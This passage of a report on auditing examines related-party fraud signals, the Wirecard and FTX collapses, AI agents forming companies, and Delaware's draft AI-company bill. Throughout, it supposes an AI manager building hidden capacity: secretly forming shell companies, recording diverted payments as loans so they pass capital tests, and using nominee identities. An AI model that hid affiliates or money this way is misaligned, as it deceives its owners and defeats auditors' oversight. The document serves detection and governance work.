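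Auditors can multiply the ratios of several signs if the signs are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely among honest firms or among fraudulent ones. Two independent signs with a ratio of 2 would raise the chance of fraud from 2% to about 7.5%. But an interest-free loan to a director and the lack of security for that loan are nearly the same sign, so together they might raise the chance to little more than 4%.

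A very common warning sign cannot be strong evidence of fraud. In the US sample for *Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards*, 46% of firms disclosed at least one related-party transaction in an average year. If 2% of all firms in the sample were fraudulent, and every fraudulent firm disclosed such a transaction, a firm with a disclosed transaction would have a 2 in 46, or 4.3%, chance of being fraudulent. The chance would be lower if some fraudulent firms disclosed no such transactions. A sign also becomes weaker evidence when more honest firms show it, as happens with new subsidiaries when companies become cheap to form.

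### Do firms with related-party deals have worse accounts?

To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers need data on honest firms as well as fraudulent ones. *The Role of Related Party Transactions in Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Henry, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) examines 83 SEC enforcement actions. Such cases can show how managers use related parties to commit fraud, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much a related-party deal raises the chance of fraud. El-Helaly cites the research to support the view that these deals are not necessarily a means of fraud and that not every type is associated with fraud cases.

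Studies comparing fraud cases with other firms have given mixed results. A study by COSO, a US body that publishes guidance on financial controls, found that companies charged with fraud by the SEC had reported more related-party transactions than companies never charged, according to MNP. But El-Helaly cites work by Bell and Carcello from 2000 that found no significant difference between fraud cases and others.

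Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2017), in *Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?*, looked instead at restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They hand-collected data on related-party transactions at firms in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, for 2001, 2004 and 2007. Firms with these transactions were more likely to restate their accounts later.

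The association came mainly from deals that seemed to reflect "tone at the top", the attitude of a firm's leaders towards honesty and rules. These tone deals include loans, consulting or legal fees and donations to charities connected with insiders. Business deals, such as buying, selling and leasing, showed a much weaker link. The bakery's flour purchases from Hall's mill would be a business deal, and a loan from the bakery to Hall would be a tone deal.

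Jorgensen and Morley (2017), in *Discussion of "Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?"*, note that the link between tone deals and restatements survived after Kohlbeck and Mayhew controlled for the firm's growth, profits, governance and auditor size. They also note that the tone deal did not itself cause the error the firm later corrected. On this account, the deal is a symptom, since directors who borrow from their own firm may also be careless or dishonest about the rest of its accounts. But many restatements correct honest mistakes, so a link with restatements does not give the likelihood ratio for fraud.

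Jorgensen and Morley also question the causal explanation for the link between tone deals and restatements. Auditors who see a tone deal may look harder and find more errors, so the firm would restate more often even if its accounts were no worse than other firms'. Suppose 10% of firms have a serious error in their accounts, whether or not they lend to their directors. Auditors catch 40% of the errors at firms with such loans, because the loans make them look harder, and 20% elsewhere. Then 4% of the firms with loans restate, compared with 2% of the others.

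Audit fees give mixed evidence on whether auditors respond to related-party transactions. Kohlbeck and Mayhew found that firms with these transactions paid lower fees than other firms, which does not suggest that their auditors did extra work. They thought managers with poor accounts might be bargaining for lighter audits. Yet firms with tone deals that later restated paid higher fees. Kohlbeck and Mayhew took this as evidence that auditors recognised the risk at those firms, but it could also mean that auditors looked harder there and found more. Jorgensen and Morley add that low fees can have more ordinary causes, such as an audit office in a cheaper city.

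Poor leadership would be a plausible explanation if a regulator or a newly hired auditor found the error, but a weaker one if the firm's own senior managers found and reported it. The databases that Kohlbeck and Mayhew used do not record who found each error.

The definitions also changed during the study. In 2006 the SEC raised the threshold for disclosing a related-party transaction from $60,000 to $120,000 and widened the definition of family to include step-relatives. An $80,000 consulting contract with a director's brother could appear in the data for 2004 and be missing in 2007. Restatements are inconsistent too, because auditors set different levels of materiality, so an error that requires one firm to restate may not require another to.

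Bhandari, Kohlbeck and Mayhew studied how firms invest, which provides some evidence that does not depend on auditors catching errors. At firms with tone deals, investment depended more on the cash the firm generated and had a distorted relationship with the firm's opportunities, as measured by its market value relative to its assets. Those firms later had lower profits and share returns, apparently because of these inefficiencies. Firms with business deals did not show the distortion. Extra scrutiny by auditors would not easily explain this difference, so it supports the division between tone and business deals. The support is not fully independent, because two of the three researchers had drawn that division themselves.

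The results may not hold outside the United States. Jorgensen and Morley report that a single shareholder or group controls about 8% of US public companies, compared with 25% in Canada. Families controlled 70% of one sample of listed Italian companies. In Hong Kong, about three-quarters of listed companies had a dominant shareholder with at least 30% of the shares. Where such owners are common, deals with them may reflect local custom, lower costs or tax rules. If so, a larger share of honest firms will have the warning sign, and its likelihood ratio will fall towards 1, the value at which it carries no information. The results may also not hold for small private businesses, such as the shop that Andon Labs' agent runs.

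### What happened when auditors looked harder

*Economic Consequences of AS 18* (Hope, Lu and Peng, 2025) compared firms before and after AS 18 required auditors to examine related parties more closely. It found that firms made fewer related-party transactions afterwards and had a lower risk of restatement. Both declines were greater at smaller firms and at firms whose related-party deals mainly benefited a chief executive, board chair or main shareholder. Smaller firms with such deals also tended to pay higher audit fees.

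*Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards*, probably an earlier version of this research, gives figures for the fall in transactions. The researchers matched 266 smaller US firms with 266 Canadian firms that AS 18 did not cover, and followed both groups from 2011 to 2016. Half of the US firms were clients of the four largest audit networks (the "Big Four"), and the rest used other auditors.

The estimates come from a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. In a hypothetical case where related-party transactions fell from 3% to 2% of assets at US firms and from 3% to 2.7% at Canadian firms, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.7 percentage points. The Canadian change stands in for what would have happened in the United States without the new standard.

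| Type of deal | Change at US firms relative to Canadian firms, in percentage points of assets | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All related-party deals | −1.32 | −2.39 |
| Tone deals | −0.74 | −2.40 |
| Business deals | −0.58 | −1.32 |

A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and chance alone rarely produces one beyond 2 in either direction. Of the declines in tone deals and business deals, only the fall in tone deals passes that test. However, the gap between the two estimates has a t-statistic of just 0.73, which chance could easily produce, so the results do not show that AS 18 discouraged only tone deals.

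Another reason for caution is that the fall of 1.3 points is surprisingly large, given that related-party deals averaged about 1.7% of assets at the smaller US firms over the whole period. A few firms with huge deals may account for much of it. However, the number of deals and the share of firms with any deals also fell.

The Canadian firms were also a poor match because their losses were much larger. The US firms lost about 3% of their assets a year on average, while the Canadian clients of the Big Four lost 14% and the other Canadian firms lost 62%. Firms in such different financial condition might have followed different paths even without AS 18. The researchers also counted 2014 as a year after the change, although AS 18 first applied to the audit of 2015 for firms with a calendar fiscal year. If firms waited for the rule to take effect, counting 2014 this way would make its effect look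 smaller than it was.

Among 320 S&P 500 firms, the researchers found no significant change in related-party deals, the fees connected with them or the firms' own rules for approving them. They suggest that the Big Four auditors may already have been doing the necessary work for their large clients.

*Related Party Transactions and Audit Quality* (Ahmed, Al-Dah and colleagues, 2024) partly conflicts with the findings of Hope and colleagues. It followed S&P 1500 firms from 2011 to 2018 and found that, after AS 18, firms with related-party transactions were less likely to restate than firms without any. The improvement came from firms with business deals. AS 18 had no effect on non-business deals, which are roughly the tone category, whereas Hope and colleagues had found the largest changes where insiders benefited most. The two teams sorted the deals differently, which may explain some of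 the disagreement. Both found that the changes came mainly at firms below the largest size.

Kohlbeck and Mayhew's data all predate AS 18, so their results may not describe firms today. Once auditors respond to a warning sign, they may prevent the errors that used to follow it, which would make the sign less predictive.

Disclosure rules may also have reduced related-party transactions. In 2006 the SEC began requiring firms to publish their policies on these transactions. *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure* (2019) links this rule to a fall in such transactions at S&P 1500 firms. But the SEC also doubled the disclosure threshold in 2006, so a simple count of disclosed deals would have fallen even if firms had changed nothing, unless the researchers removed deals below the new threshold from the earlier years.

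More fundamentally, these studies rely on company filings, so they can count only the deals that firms disclose. A fall in disclosed deals could mean that managers made fewer deals or hid more of them. The drop in restatements supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because firms restate only the errors that have been found.

### Which deals are worth an auditor's attention

An auditor learns little from a disclosed purchase, sale or lease between affiliates. Such deals are common, and Kohlbeck and Mayhew found little connection between them and later restatements. The deals may deserve more attention at a firm that already looks risky. *Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards* reports that business deals between affiliates fell after AS 18, mainly at US firms whose accounts resembled those in past SEC enforcement cases.

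Loans and fees to directors, officers and major shareholders are more informative warning signs. They are associated with more restatements and worse investment, at least in the United States. Nothing in this research suggests that a loan to a director makes fraud likely, but such a loan is a reason to ask more questions and check the rest of the accounts more carefully.

The strongest signs are probably those that honest firms have little reason to produce, such as a related party that managers concealed, a buyer who pays with the seller's money, or a loan that the parties reverse a few days after each reporting date. This judgement rests on known frauds, because none of these studies measured how often honest firms do such things. By Bayes' rule, a sign must be 49 times as common in fraudulent firms as in honest ones to raise the chance of fraud from 2% to 50%. If it appears in one fraudulent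 firm in five, it can appear in no more than about one honest firm in 245. Refco's pattern of reversed loans could plausibly meet that standard, but a rush of sales before year-end could not.

The warning signs with the best statistical support, loans and payments to insiders, may be the least useful for an AI-run firm, because an AI manager building hidden capacity might make neither. A concealed affiliate or a reversed loan would still be suspicious, regardless of who benefited.

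## Wirecard and FTX: invented partners and a privileged affiliate, 2020 to 2022

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after two banks disowned documents that seemed to show where it kept €1.9 billion. The business that supposedly earned the money had probably never existed. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. It had real customers, but settings in its software let an affiliate take their money.

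### Wirecard's three partners

Wirecard handled card payments for shops and websites. It was worth €24.6 billion when it joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in September 2018, according to Fortune (2020). Wirecard said three other firms processed payments on its behalf in parts of Asia. They were Senjo in Singapore, Al Alam in Dubai and PayEasy in the Philippines, according to finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026).

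Wirecard referred merchants to partners, which processed their card payments. If a merchant paid a fee of €3 and the partner kept €1 as commission, Wirecard recorded €3 of revenue and €1 of cost, and the partner owed Wirecard €2. The Financial Times reported that three partners accounted for just over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

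After this and other critical articles, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) found that most of the money the partners owed Wirecard had supposedly gone into escrow accounts held by a trustee. Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses from cancelled purchases, and the escrow money secured that promise. This gave Wirecard an explanation for why so much of its profit never reached its own bank accounts.

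For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements, which came from a bank that Wirecard owned. For roughly €1 billion more, its only evidence was the trustee's assurance.

Wirecard's lending to its partners also matched one of the older warning signs. In 2018 the company gave two of them unsecured credit lines of €150 million and €100 million, and it could not show KPMG that it had properly assessed whether they could repay.

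### Who confirmed the money

Wirecard's auditor, EY, had confirmations from the partners of what they owed and from the trustee of what it held. Each quarter the trustee gave a single total for each Wirecard company, without listing any payments, and Wirecard's bookkeepers adjusted the books to match it in one entry. KPMG found no differences between the books and the trustee's figures, but it could hardly have found any because Wirecard had copied those figures into its books.

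KPMG asked for statements from the bank where the trustee kept the money but never received them. The trustee had ended its contract in the last quarter of 2019, around the time the investigation began, and no longer answered Wirecard's enquiries. It had recommended an Asian law firm as its successor. Wirecard could not produce evidence that it had checked the reliability of either the trustee or the law firm.

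The new trustee supposedly kept the money at two other banks. KPMG received copies of statements showing that each account had opened in December 2019 with €1,000 and received a second payment on 16 December. The statements named only the trustee, not Wirecard. On 4 March 2020 KPMG's investigators visited one of the banks, where a branch employee told them the money was held for Wirecard. Later that month EY gave KPMG scans of letters from both banks that named Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners.

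KPMG noticed that the letters from one bank showed a balance for each account that was €1,000 lower than on the statements. It was told that the bank had left out the opening deposit because it belonged to the trustee. That was plausible, but only the bank could say whether the letters were real. KPMG wanted an answer from the department at each bank that handles such enquiries, but the pandemic delayed this.

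In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not say whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. But Wirecard told investors in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenue had been "verified" to the standard of an annual audit, and cited the confirmations from the partners and trustees.

In June, the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI), told EY that the documents were spurious, according to BloombergQuint's *No Missing Wirecard Funds in Philippines, Central Bank Says*. BPI said that Wirecard was not a client. BDO said that its document carried forged signatures of bank officers, the Macau Daily Times reported. On 18 June, Wirecard disclosed in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that EY lacked evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance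 sheet. Four days later, Wirecard announced that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency the same month.

The head of the Philippine anti-money-laundering agency later told Wright, in *Wirecard*, that the banks had dismissed the junior officers involved in issuing the documents. KPMG was therefore right not to rely on the branch visit. An auditor who visits a bank in person can still meet someone who is part of the deception or has been deceived.

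EY approved Wirecard's accounts without qualification for almost a decade. A special investigator for the German parliament found that EY had relied on what Wirecard told it instead of on neutral parties such as banks, according to a person familiar with the secret report whom Bloomberg quoted in *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*.

Responsibility is still in dispute. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with two other former managers. One of them, Oliver Bellenhaus, has largely confirmed the prosecution's case that the revenue was invented. Braun says that the business was real and that other managers stole the profits without his knowledge. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign of either the business or the theft, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.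 The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

### Why matching records proved so little

Late in its investigation, KPMG received more than 200 million records of card payments that the partners had supposedly processed in December 2019. It compared them with the partners' statements for that month, and the totals differed by no more than 0.017%. KPMG had not finished its analysis and stressed that the results could change, but so far it had found no significant reason to doubt the data were authentic.

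This close match is weak evidence that the payments were real, because the records came from Wirecard's own platform. The totals would also match if somebody had generated the records to fit the statements, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however many records there are. For better evidence, KPMG planned to look for the matching payments in the escrow accounts and to ask a sample of the merchants whether they had made the sales.

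The Financial Times had already obtained internal documents listing 34 customers of one partner and tried to question those customers. It found that eight had closed by the time Wirecard recorded sales for them in 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of merchants. KPMG asked which companies the labels represented in 2016 to 2018, but Wirecard never provided a list. It did provide one for 2019, and KPMG found 32 of the 33 companies in official registers, which showed that those companies existed but not that they had done any business with the partner.

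As with Crest's invoice to the bakery, evidence that passes through the manager is weak even when it is plentiful and consistent. Wirecard was exposed by an answer from a source it didn't control. Such outside evidence matters more when the manager is an AI, because an AI could produce contracts, minutes and millions of consistent records with very little effort.

### How FTX's deposits reached Alameda

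Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded Alameda, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and launched FTX in 2019. Bankman-Fried openly owned 90% of Alameda and most of FTX, which made the two firms affiliates. In August 2022, Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, said in an interview that he owned both but that FTX gave Alameda no special treatment.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, described a very different relationship in its *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022). A complaint contains only allegations, but Wang pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit commodities fraud, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

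When FTX opened, it did not have the bank accounts it needed to hold customers' money, so it told customers to wire their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. Some of these belonged to North Dimension, a Delaware shell company that Alameda owned. The CFTC alleged that the shell company's name deliberately did not reveal the connection. Alameda's staff entered each deposit in FTX's ledger by hand, so customers who logged in to FTX saw the correct balance even though Alameda had the money.

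FTX opened its own accounts for customers' money around August 2020, but it left the earlier deposits with Alameda, and some customers kept paying into the old accounts. Alameda's debt for these deposits peaked at about $8 billion.

Customers could have noticed that they were paying North Dimension rather than FTX, and an unexplained company handling a payment is a familiar warning sign. An auditor could have added up the dollars that FTX owed its customers and compared the total with the balances in FTX's own bank accounts.

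### An overdraft written into software

Alameda could also take customers' money through its trading account on FTX. To see how, suppose a customer deposits $1 million on an exchange, borrows $4 million and buys $5 million of a coin. The exchange automatically sells the coins if the customer's own stake falls below 5% of the coins' value. This sale, called liquidation, protects the exchange and its other customers from a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

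| Fall in the coin's price | Value of the coins | Left after the $4m debt | Ordinary account | Account exempt from liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5m | $0.5m | Stays open | Stays open |
| 16% | $4.2m | $0.2m | Exchange sells and recovers its $4m | Stays open |
| 40% | $3.0m | −$1.0m | Already closed | Owes $1m more than it holds |

FTX's software exempted Alameda from liquidation, and a setting called the "allow negative flag" let Alameda trade with assets it did not have. FTX raised Alameda's borrowing limit over time to about $65 billion, according to a complaint by the CFTC (2023) against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Alameda could withdraw what it borrowed and spend it elsewhere. The SEC alleged that no other customer had these privileges, according to The Deep Dive.

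Some of this access had a business purpose. Alameda was a market maker, a firm that is always ready to buy or sell so that other customers can trade. It sometimes sold coins before it had acquired them, and for that it needed an account that could go negative. It also exchanged one kind of digital dollar for another for FTX. The CFTC acknowledged that Singh knew of business reasons for at least some of the access, and alleged that he only gradually realised it also allowed Alameda to misuse customers' money.

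In May and June 2022, cryptocurrency prices crashed and lenders demanded their money back from Alameda. Alameda did not have enough cash, so it took several billion dollars more from FTX to repay them. Nobody had to negotiate a new loan, because the software already allowed Alameda to take the money.

### Where the favour left a trace

A bank that gives a company an overdraft normally signs an agreement with it, and someone at the bank approves the limit. FTX could give Alameda the same benefit by changing a setting. A ledger records money that has moved, so the overdraft would not appear there until Alameda used it. An auditor who read every contract and ledger entry on the day FTX changed the setting could have missed the overdraft.

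Once Alameda began to borrow, the ledger did show a debt. By mid-2022 it showed that Alameda owed about $8 billion for customers' deposits, more than FTX had ever earned in revenue. Singh then moved this debt to another account, which Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's account". The account belonged to Alameda, but it was labeled "FTX fiat old" and, unlike Alameda's other accounts, had no Alameda email address.

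In its 2022 complaint, the CFTC alleged that the move was partly meant to reduce the risk that someone would discover the debt. In its complaint against Singh, it said the move was also partly meant to stop Alameda paying interest. The move removed a clue, since interest had also been a sign of the hidden debt at Refco.

But the new account kept the old privileges, including the "allow negative" flag and the exemption from liquidation. Searching the ledger for every account with those privileges would have found it, even if a search for Alameda's name had missed it.

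Very few people could run that search. Wang and Singh oversaw the code, and developers under them wrote parts of it, but customers and investors had no access to it. The code's history also recorded who had changed it. The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda liabilities, CFTC says* (2022) reports that Bloomberg used Singh's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to establish that he had annotated code linked to the Korean account.

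An outside auditor with permission to read FTX's systems could have asked for three lists: the accounts that could go negative, the largest borrowing limits, and the accounts that had fallen below the liquidation threshold without being liquidated. FTX kept the borrowing limits in a database, so reading the code would not have been enough. The exemption from liquidation appeared in several places in the code, and an auditor who found one might have missed the others. The third list avoids this problem because it shows how the exchange actually treated each account, but it still depends on records that FTX's engineers could have altered.

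FTX's share register correctly showed that Alameda was an affiliate, but not how FTX favoured it. In an AI-run firm, the register might not even show the affiliation. If the same AI manager can approve payments at two companies, or change the spending limits at both, those permissions may be the only record that the companies are under common control.

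## AI agents gain the means to form companies, 2025 to 2026

By mid-2026 AI agents could file the papers for a new US company, apply for its tax number and open its bank account. A human still had to supply an identity, but that person's name often appeared only in private files. Delaware has drafted a bill for companies run openly by AI. The bill would give a company's owner far more records than an ordinary firm keeps, but it would not expressly stop the AI from forming other companies.

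### What it takes to form a company

The usual choice for a small US business is a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, generally do not have to pay its debts. To trade, an LLC needs a state filing, a tax number and a bank account.

Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), organisers forming a company must give its name and the name and address of an agent who will accept legal papers for it, but they do not have to name an owner. Ohio and Delaware each charge roughly $100 to file, and firms that act as agents typically charge $50 to $300 a year.

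The tax number, an employer identification number, is free. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires the applicant to name a "responsible party", a human who ultimately controls the company and has a taxpayer number. Banks must then identify the beneficial owners of a business that opens an account. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, points out that a computer program cannot meet either requirement.

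| Step | Typical cost | What a human supplies | Who can see the owner's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| State filing | About $100, plus the agent's fee | A signature | Possibly nobody, since the form may omit it |
| Tax number | Free | A name and taxpayer number | The IRS |
| Bank account | Often free | Proof of identity | The bank |

Forming a company costs about $200, which covers the filing and a year of a registered agent's services. The $48,000 that Crest billed the bakery would pay for 240 companies, so cost would not stop an AI manager from forming several. The identity checks are more of an obstacle, but the bakery's auditor cannot simply look up the records they produce.

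A federal register would have given investigators another source. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. In March 2025 FinCEN, which kept the register, exempted companies formed in the United States but not those formed abroad that register to do business in a US state. In May 2026 BlockEden.xyz listed the reporting duty among the legal problems facing an AI-run company, but it overlooked the exemption. FinCEN made the change by rule, so a later rule could restore the duty.

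The register was not open to the public, so an ordinary auditor could not have searched it even before the exemption. The exemption matters more to the police and banks, which could have compared the owner's name a company gave them with the one it gave the government. For a company formed in the United States, the bank's check is now often the only time anyone asks for proof of who owns it.

### Manfred's company

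On 1 May 2026 the ClawBank project announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed a company, Aineko LLC of Ohio. ClawBank said the agent had completed the IRS form online, received a tax number within seconds, opened an insured bank account and created a cryptocurrency wallet. It planned to have the agent trading cryptocurrency by the end of the month. Claw Times reported that Justice Conder, ClawBank's developer, told CoinDesk that no agent had done this before, as far as ClawBank knew.

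Reports conflict on what part humans played in forming Aineko. BlockEden.xyz reported that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times reported that US law allows an agent to incorporate a company only if a human co-signs the initial filing. Ohio's articles of organisation would not establish who owns Aineko, because the signer need not be an owner and the form does not require an owner's name.

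Claw Times also described the company as belonging to the agent, which is hard to reconcile with the tax form and the bank's identity check, since both require a human. BlockEden.xyz saw two possibilities at each step. Conder or someone else may have lent an identity, in which case a person fronts the company and the agent only operates it. Otherwise, the IRS received an inaccurate form and the bank made an unexplained exception. ClawBank said that ownership and tax rules still applied "where required", without naming a person.

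More likely, a human was behind the account, since that explanation doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. If so, Manfred did clerical work that a formation agent would have done for a small fee. This still matters for detecting hidden capacity, because a formation agent may remember a manager's request, and there is no such witness when an AI fills in the forms itself.

Conder announced Manfred's company, Aineko, to the press. But someone who found it in Ohio's register would not have learned from the required entries that an AI ran it.

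### A company from a prompt

Four weeks later the financial technology firm Meow began selling a similar service to anyone. Its launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* by Arvanaghi (2026), describes how customers can form an LLC or several other kinds of entity in any US state, open a bank account, issue a payment card and send a first invoice, all in one conversation with an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT.

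In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a post on Meow's own blog, Crawford (2026) described using the service. Claude prompted Crawford for the type of company, its state, its name and its beneficial owner. For the last of these, Crawford used a phone to give the identity-checking firm Plaid a driver's licence, a social security number and a selfie. Plaid sent Claude a token confirming that the check had succeeded, but did not share the documents.

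Claude then filed the papers in Delaware and applied for the tax number. Meow's partner bank reviewed the application and opened the account. Crawford answered questions about the source of the company's funds and told Claude whom to invoice and for how much. Crawford's claim that only the identity check needed a human therefore slightly overstates the automation.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had earlier told the state's AI commission that an AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process, Government Technology reported. In Crawford's account, the only human touch Delaware's filing needed was the answers to a few questions. A check on the bank's side did require a human.

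That check shows that a real person agreed to be the owner, but not that the person understood what the company was for or would ever look at it again. The bakery's AI manager could form Crest this way by asking Hall to confirm her identity for a "new payments account". Hall would then own Crest on paper, and she might not know that it existed. The AI manager could also pay a stranger to take the selfie, much as older shell companies paid nominee directors.

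If Hall had passed the identity check herself, the bank would have a file in her name, and she could ask for it. Comparing every identity check she had completed with the companies she knew about would expose Crest. If the AI manager had used a stranger, this comparison wouldn't help, and the auditor would have to start from the payments.

By default, an agent using Meow cannot move money. The owner has to switch on wires and other transfers, and can set a daily cap and a limit for each payment. Meow logs the agent's actions in the same place as human actions. Crawford's card had a monthly limit of $5,000. These controls would restrict an agent's spending from an account that its owner knows about.

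Arvanaghi wrote that the model never sees the customer's account and routing numbers, but in the demonstration Crawford described, the agent returned both in the chat. Meow may have changed the service between the two posts, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise. Either way, an auditor would test the controls on the live account before relying on them.

Meow also recommends that customers give each agent its own company, which limits what a faulty agent can lose but makes new companies less unusual.

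### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is the legal home of about two-thirds of the largest US companies, so other states tend to notice its company law. A state committee spent a year studying AI agents and in June 2026 published a draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, which would have exactly one owner, called the member. In this report's terms, the member is the principal.

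AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months. A committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would choose the participants, and each test could last up to 24 months. An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, but it could deal only with other organisations, not with individual consumers.

The most useful provision for an auditor is the duty to keep records. The AI manager would have to document its every action in a signed record, and an electronic signature would be enough. The member could see any record the AIC maintained. The member would also have to keep all records of the test, including all the AI's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test ended, and show them to the state on request.

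Few human managers have worked under such a rule. At Enron, an auditor had to find a letter about a $6.6 million deposit among the papers of several firms. An AI manager that arranged a similar deposit would have to record it. If it formed a company without recording it, the omission would break the law whatever the company was for, so the auditor would not have to prove a motive. The auditor would still need another way to find the company, because an AI may leave things out of a log it writes itself.

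The member's right of access also covers only the AIC's own files. If the AI manager secretly ran an ordinary LLC, that right would not extend to the LLC's bank statements or contracts. The member would see the $48,000 leave the AIC, with an invoice and a signed record of the payment, but not what the LLC did with the money.

#### What the capital test would catch

The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other conditions, the AIC's total assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the secretary of state, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or in securities it can quickly turn into cash.

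Suppose the minimum is $50,000. An AIC owes $240,000, so it needs more than $290,000 in assets. Its AI manager sends $15,000 to a hidden company.

| | Cash | Other assets | Total | Capital test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $80,000 | $220,000 | $300,000 | Passes |
| Recorded as a fee | $65,000 | $220,000 | $285,000 | Fails |
| Recorded as a loan | $65,000 | $235,000 | $300,000 | Passes |

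The last two rows show the same payment to the same recipient. If the AI manager records it as a fee, the member must put in more capital and will probably ask why. If the manager records it as a loan, the accounts still show $300,000 of assets, although the borrower may never repay. The test is reliable only if the assets are valued accurately, and the draft does not require an outside audit of the accounts.

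Cash that the AIC has pledged as collateral does not count towards the minimum, which closes one old loophole. Under this rule, the cash that Barclays demanded as security in the Chewco deal would not have counted.

The draft also limits payments to the member, so that the owner cannot empty the AIC and leave its creditors with nothing. But it defines a "distribution" as a transfer to the member, so the limit would not cover a fee paid to another company that the member owns or that the AI manager runs. The general duty to stay adequately capitalized would still apply.

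#### Forming other companies

Under the draft, an AIC may not be the member of another AIC, so one AI-run company cannot directly own another. But the draft does not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC, and a Delaware LLC may be the member of an AIC. As written, the draft could allow an AIC to own an LLC that owned a second AIC.

The sandbox committee would have to approve the second AIC, and it might notice the connection. But the list of what the application form must include does not expressly mention the applicant's owners. Only an organisation can apply to join the sandbox, so every AIC's member would be a company or similar entity. The public certificate would name that member but not the people behind it.

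The certificate would also state that an AI agent manages the company, without identifying the agent. The member's operating agreement with the AIC has to summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but nobody has to file that agreement with the state. If one AI ran two AICs for different owners, neither owner could learn this from the register.

The draft does not require an AIC to disclose related-party transactions. Before dealing with another organisation, an AIC must give the name of its member, its registration number, the date the test ends and the place to send complaints. It does not have to say whether the same AI manages both sides. It does not have to tell its own member either, except through the signed records, which the member would have to read and understand.

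Several general provisions could fill part of this gap:

- An AIC has power to act only within its statement of purpose. If the purpose were to sell bread in Dover, forming a software company would probably fall outside it, and a court could dissolve the AIC for that.
- The operating agreement binds the AI agent, so a member could write in a ban on forming companies or on dealing with any company the agent runs.
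- The AI manager is legally an agent of the AIC, and agents ordinarily owe their principals loyalty. A court might infer a duty to disclose a conflict of interest, although no court has yet decided what loyalty requires of a program.
- The AIC is presumed to know whatever its AI agent knows, and the agent is presumed to intend what it does. An AIC could not easily plead ignorance of an affiliate that its own AI manager controlled.

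The sandbox committee could also solve the problem without waiting for the legislature, because it can make rules and attach conditions to each approval. It could require every AIC to list the companies that its AI manager has formed, owns or can direct. Omitting a company would then be a false answer, as it is under the PCAOB's rules.

### The case for a visible legal form

The bill's supporters claim that AI-run companies will exist whatever the law does. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and that a recognised legal form would make an agent's conduct visible and give injured parties someone to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks if the United States offers no such form. Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would chair the sandbox committee, and Nay founded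 Norm Ai, a legal technology company that leads the state's partnership with industry on the project.

The Manfred case and Meow's service support the first part of this argument, since agents were forming ordinary companies before the bill was public. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also sees a gap that existing law cannot close by itself. Courts need to identify who is responsible for a harm, trace its cause, decide who authorised it and find money to pay for it. The AIC partly addresses each need with a named member, signed records, a statement of purpose and minimum capital.

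The argument is weaker for an AI that wants to hide something. Nay argued in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI from running an ordinary company with no human in charge. An AI manager building hidden capacity would have no reason to choose a company with "AIC" in its name and a duty to log everything when it could form an LLC instead.

A visible form could still help indirectly, by changing what honest firms do. Suppose that nine in ten honest AI-run companies registered as AICs, while eight in ten of those used for concealment remained ordinary LLCs. LLCs would then be eight times as common among the AI-run companies used for concealment as among the honest ones, which would make the LLC form a useful warning sign. But a trial open to a few selected applicants cannot produce that pattern, because nearly all honest AI-run firms would still be ordinary companies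 and the ratio would stay close to 1.

Legal scholars have proposed a related form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate, so that anyone dealing with an AI could trace its actions to a particular company and then to a human owner.

The A-corp is also meant to solve the harder problem of deciding what counts as one AI. Thousands of copies of the same model may be running at once, with different instructions and no shared memory. Proponents expect the AIs that run an A-corp to keep its money and accounts away from AIs with other goals, so each A-corp would come to behave as a single unit that the law could reward or penalise.

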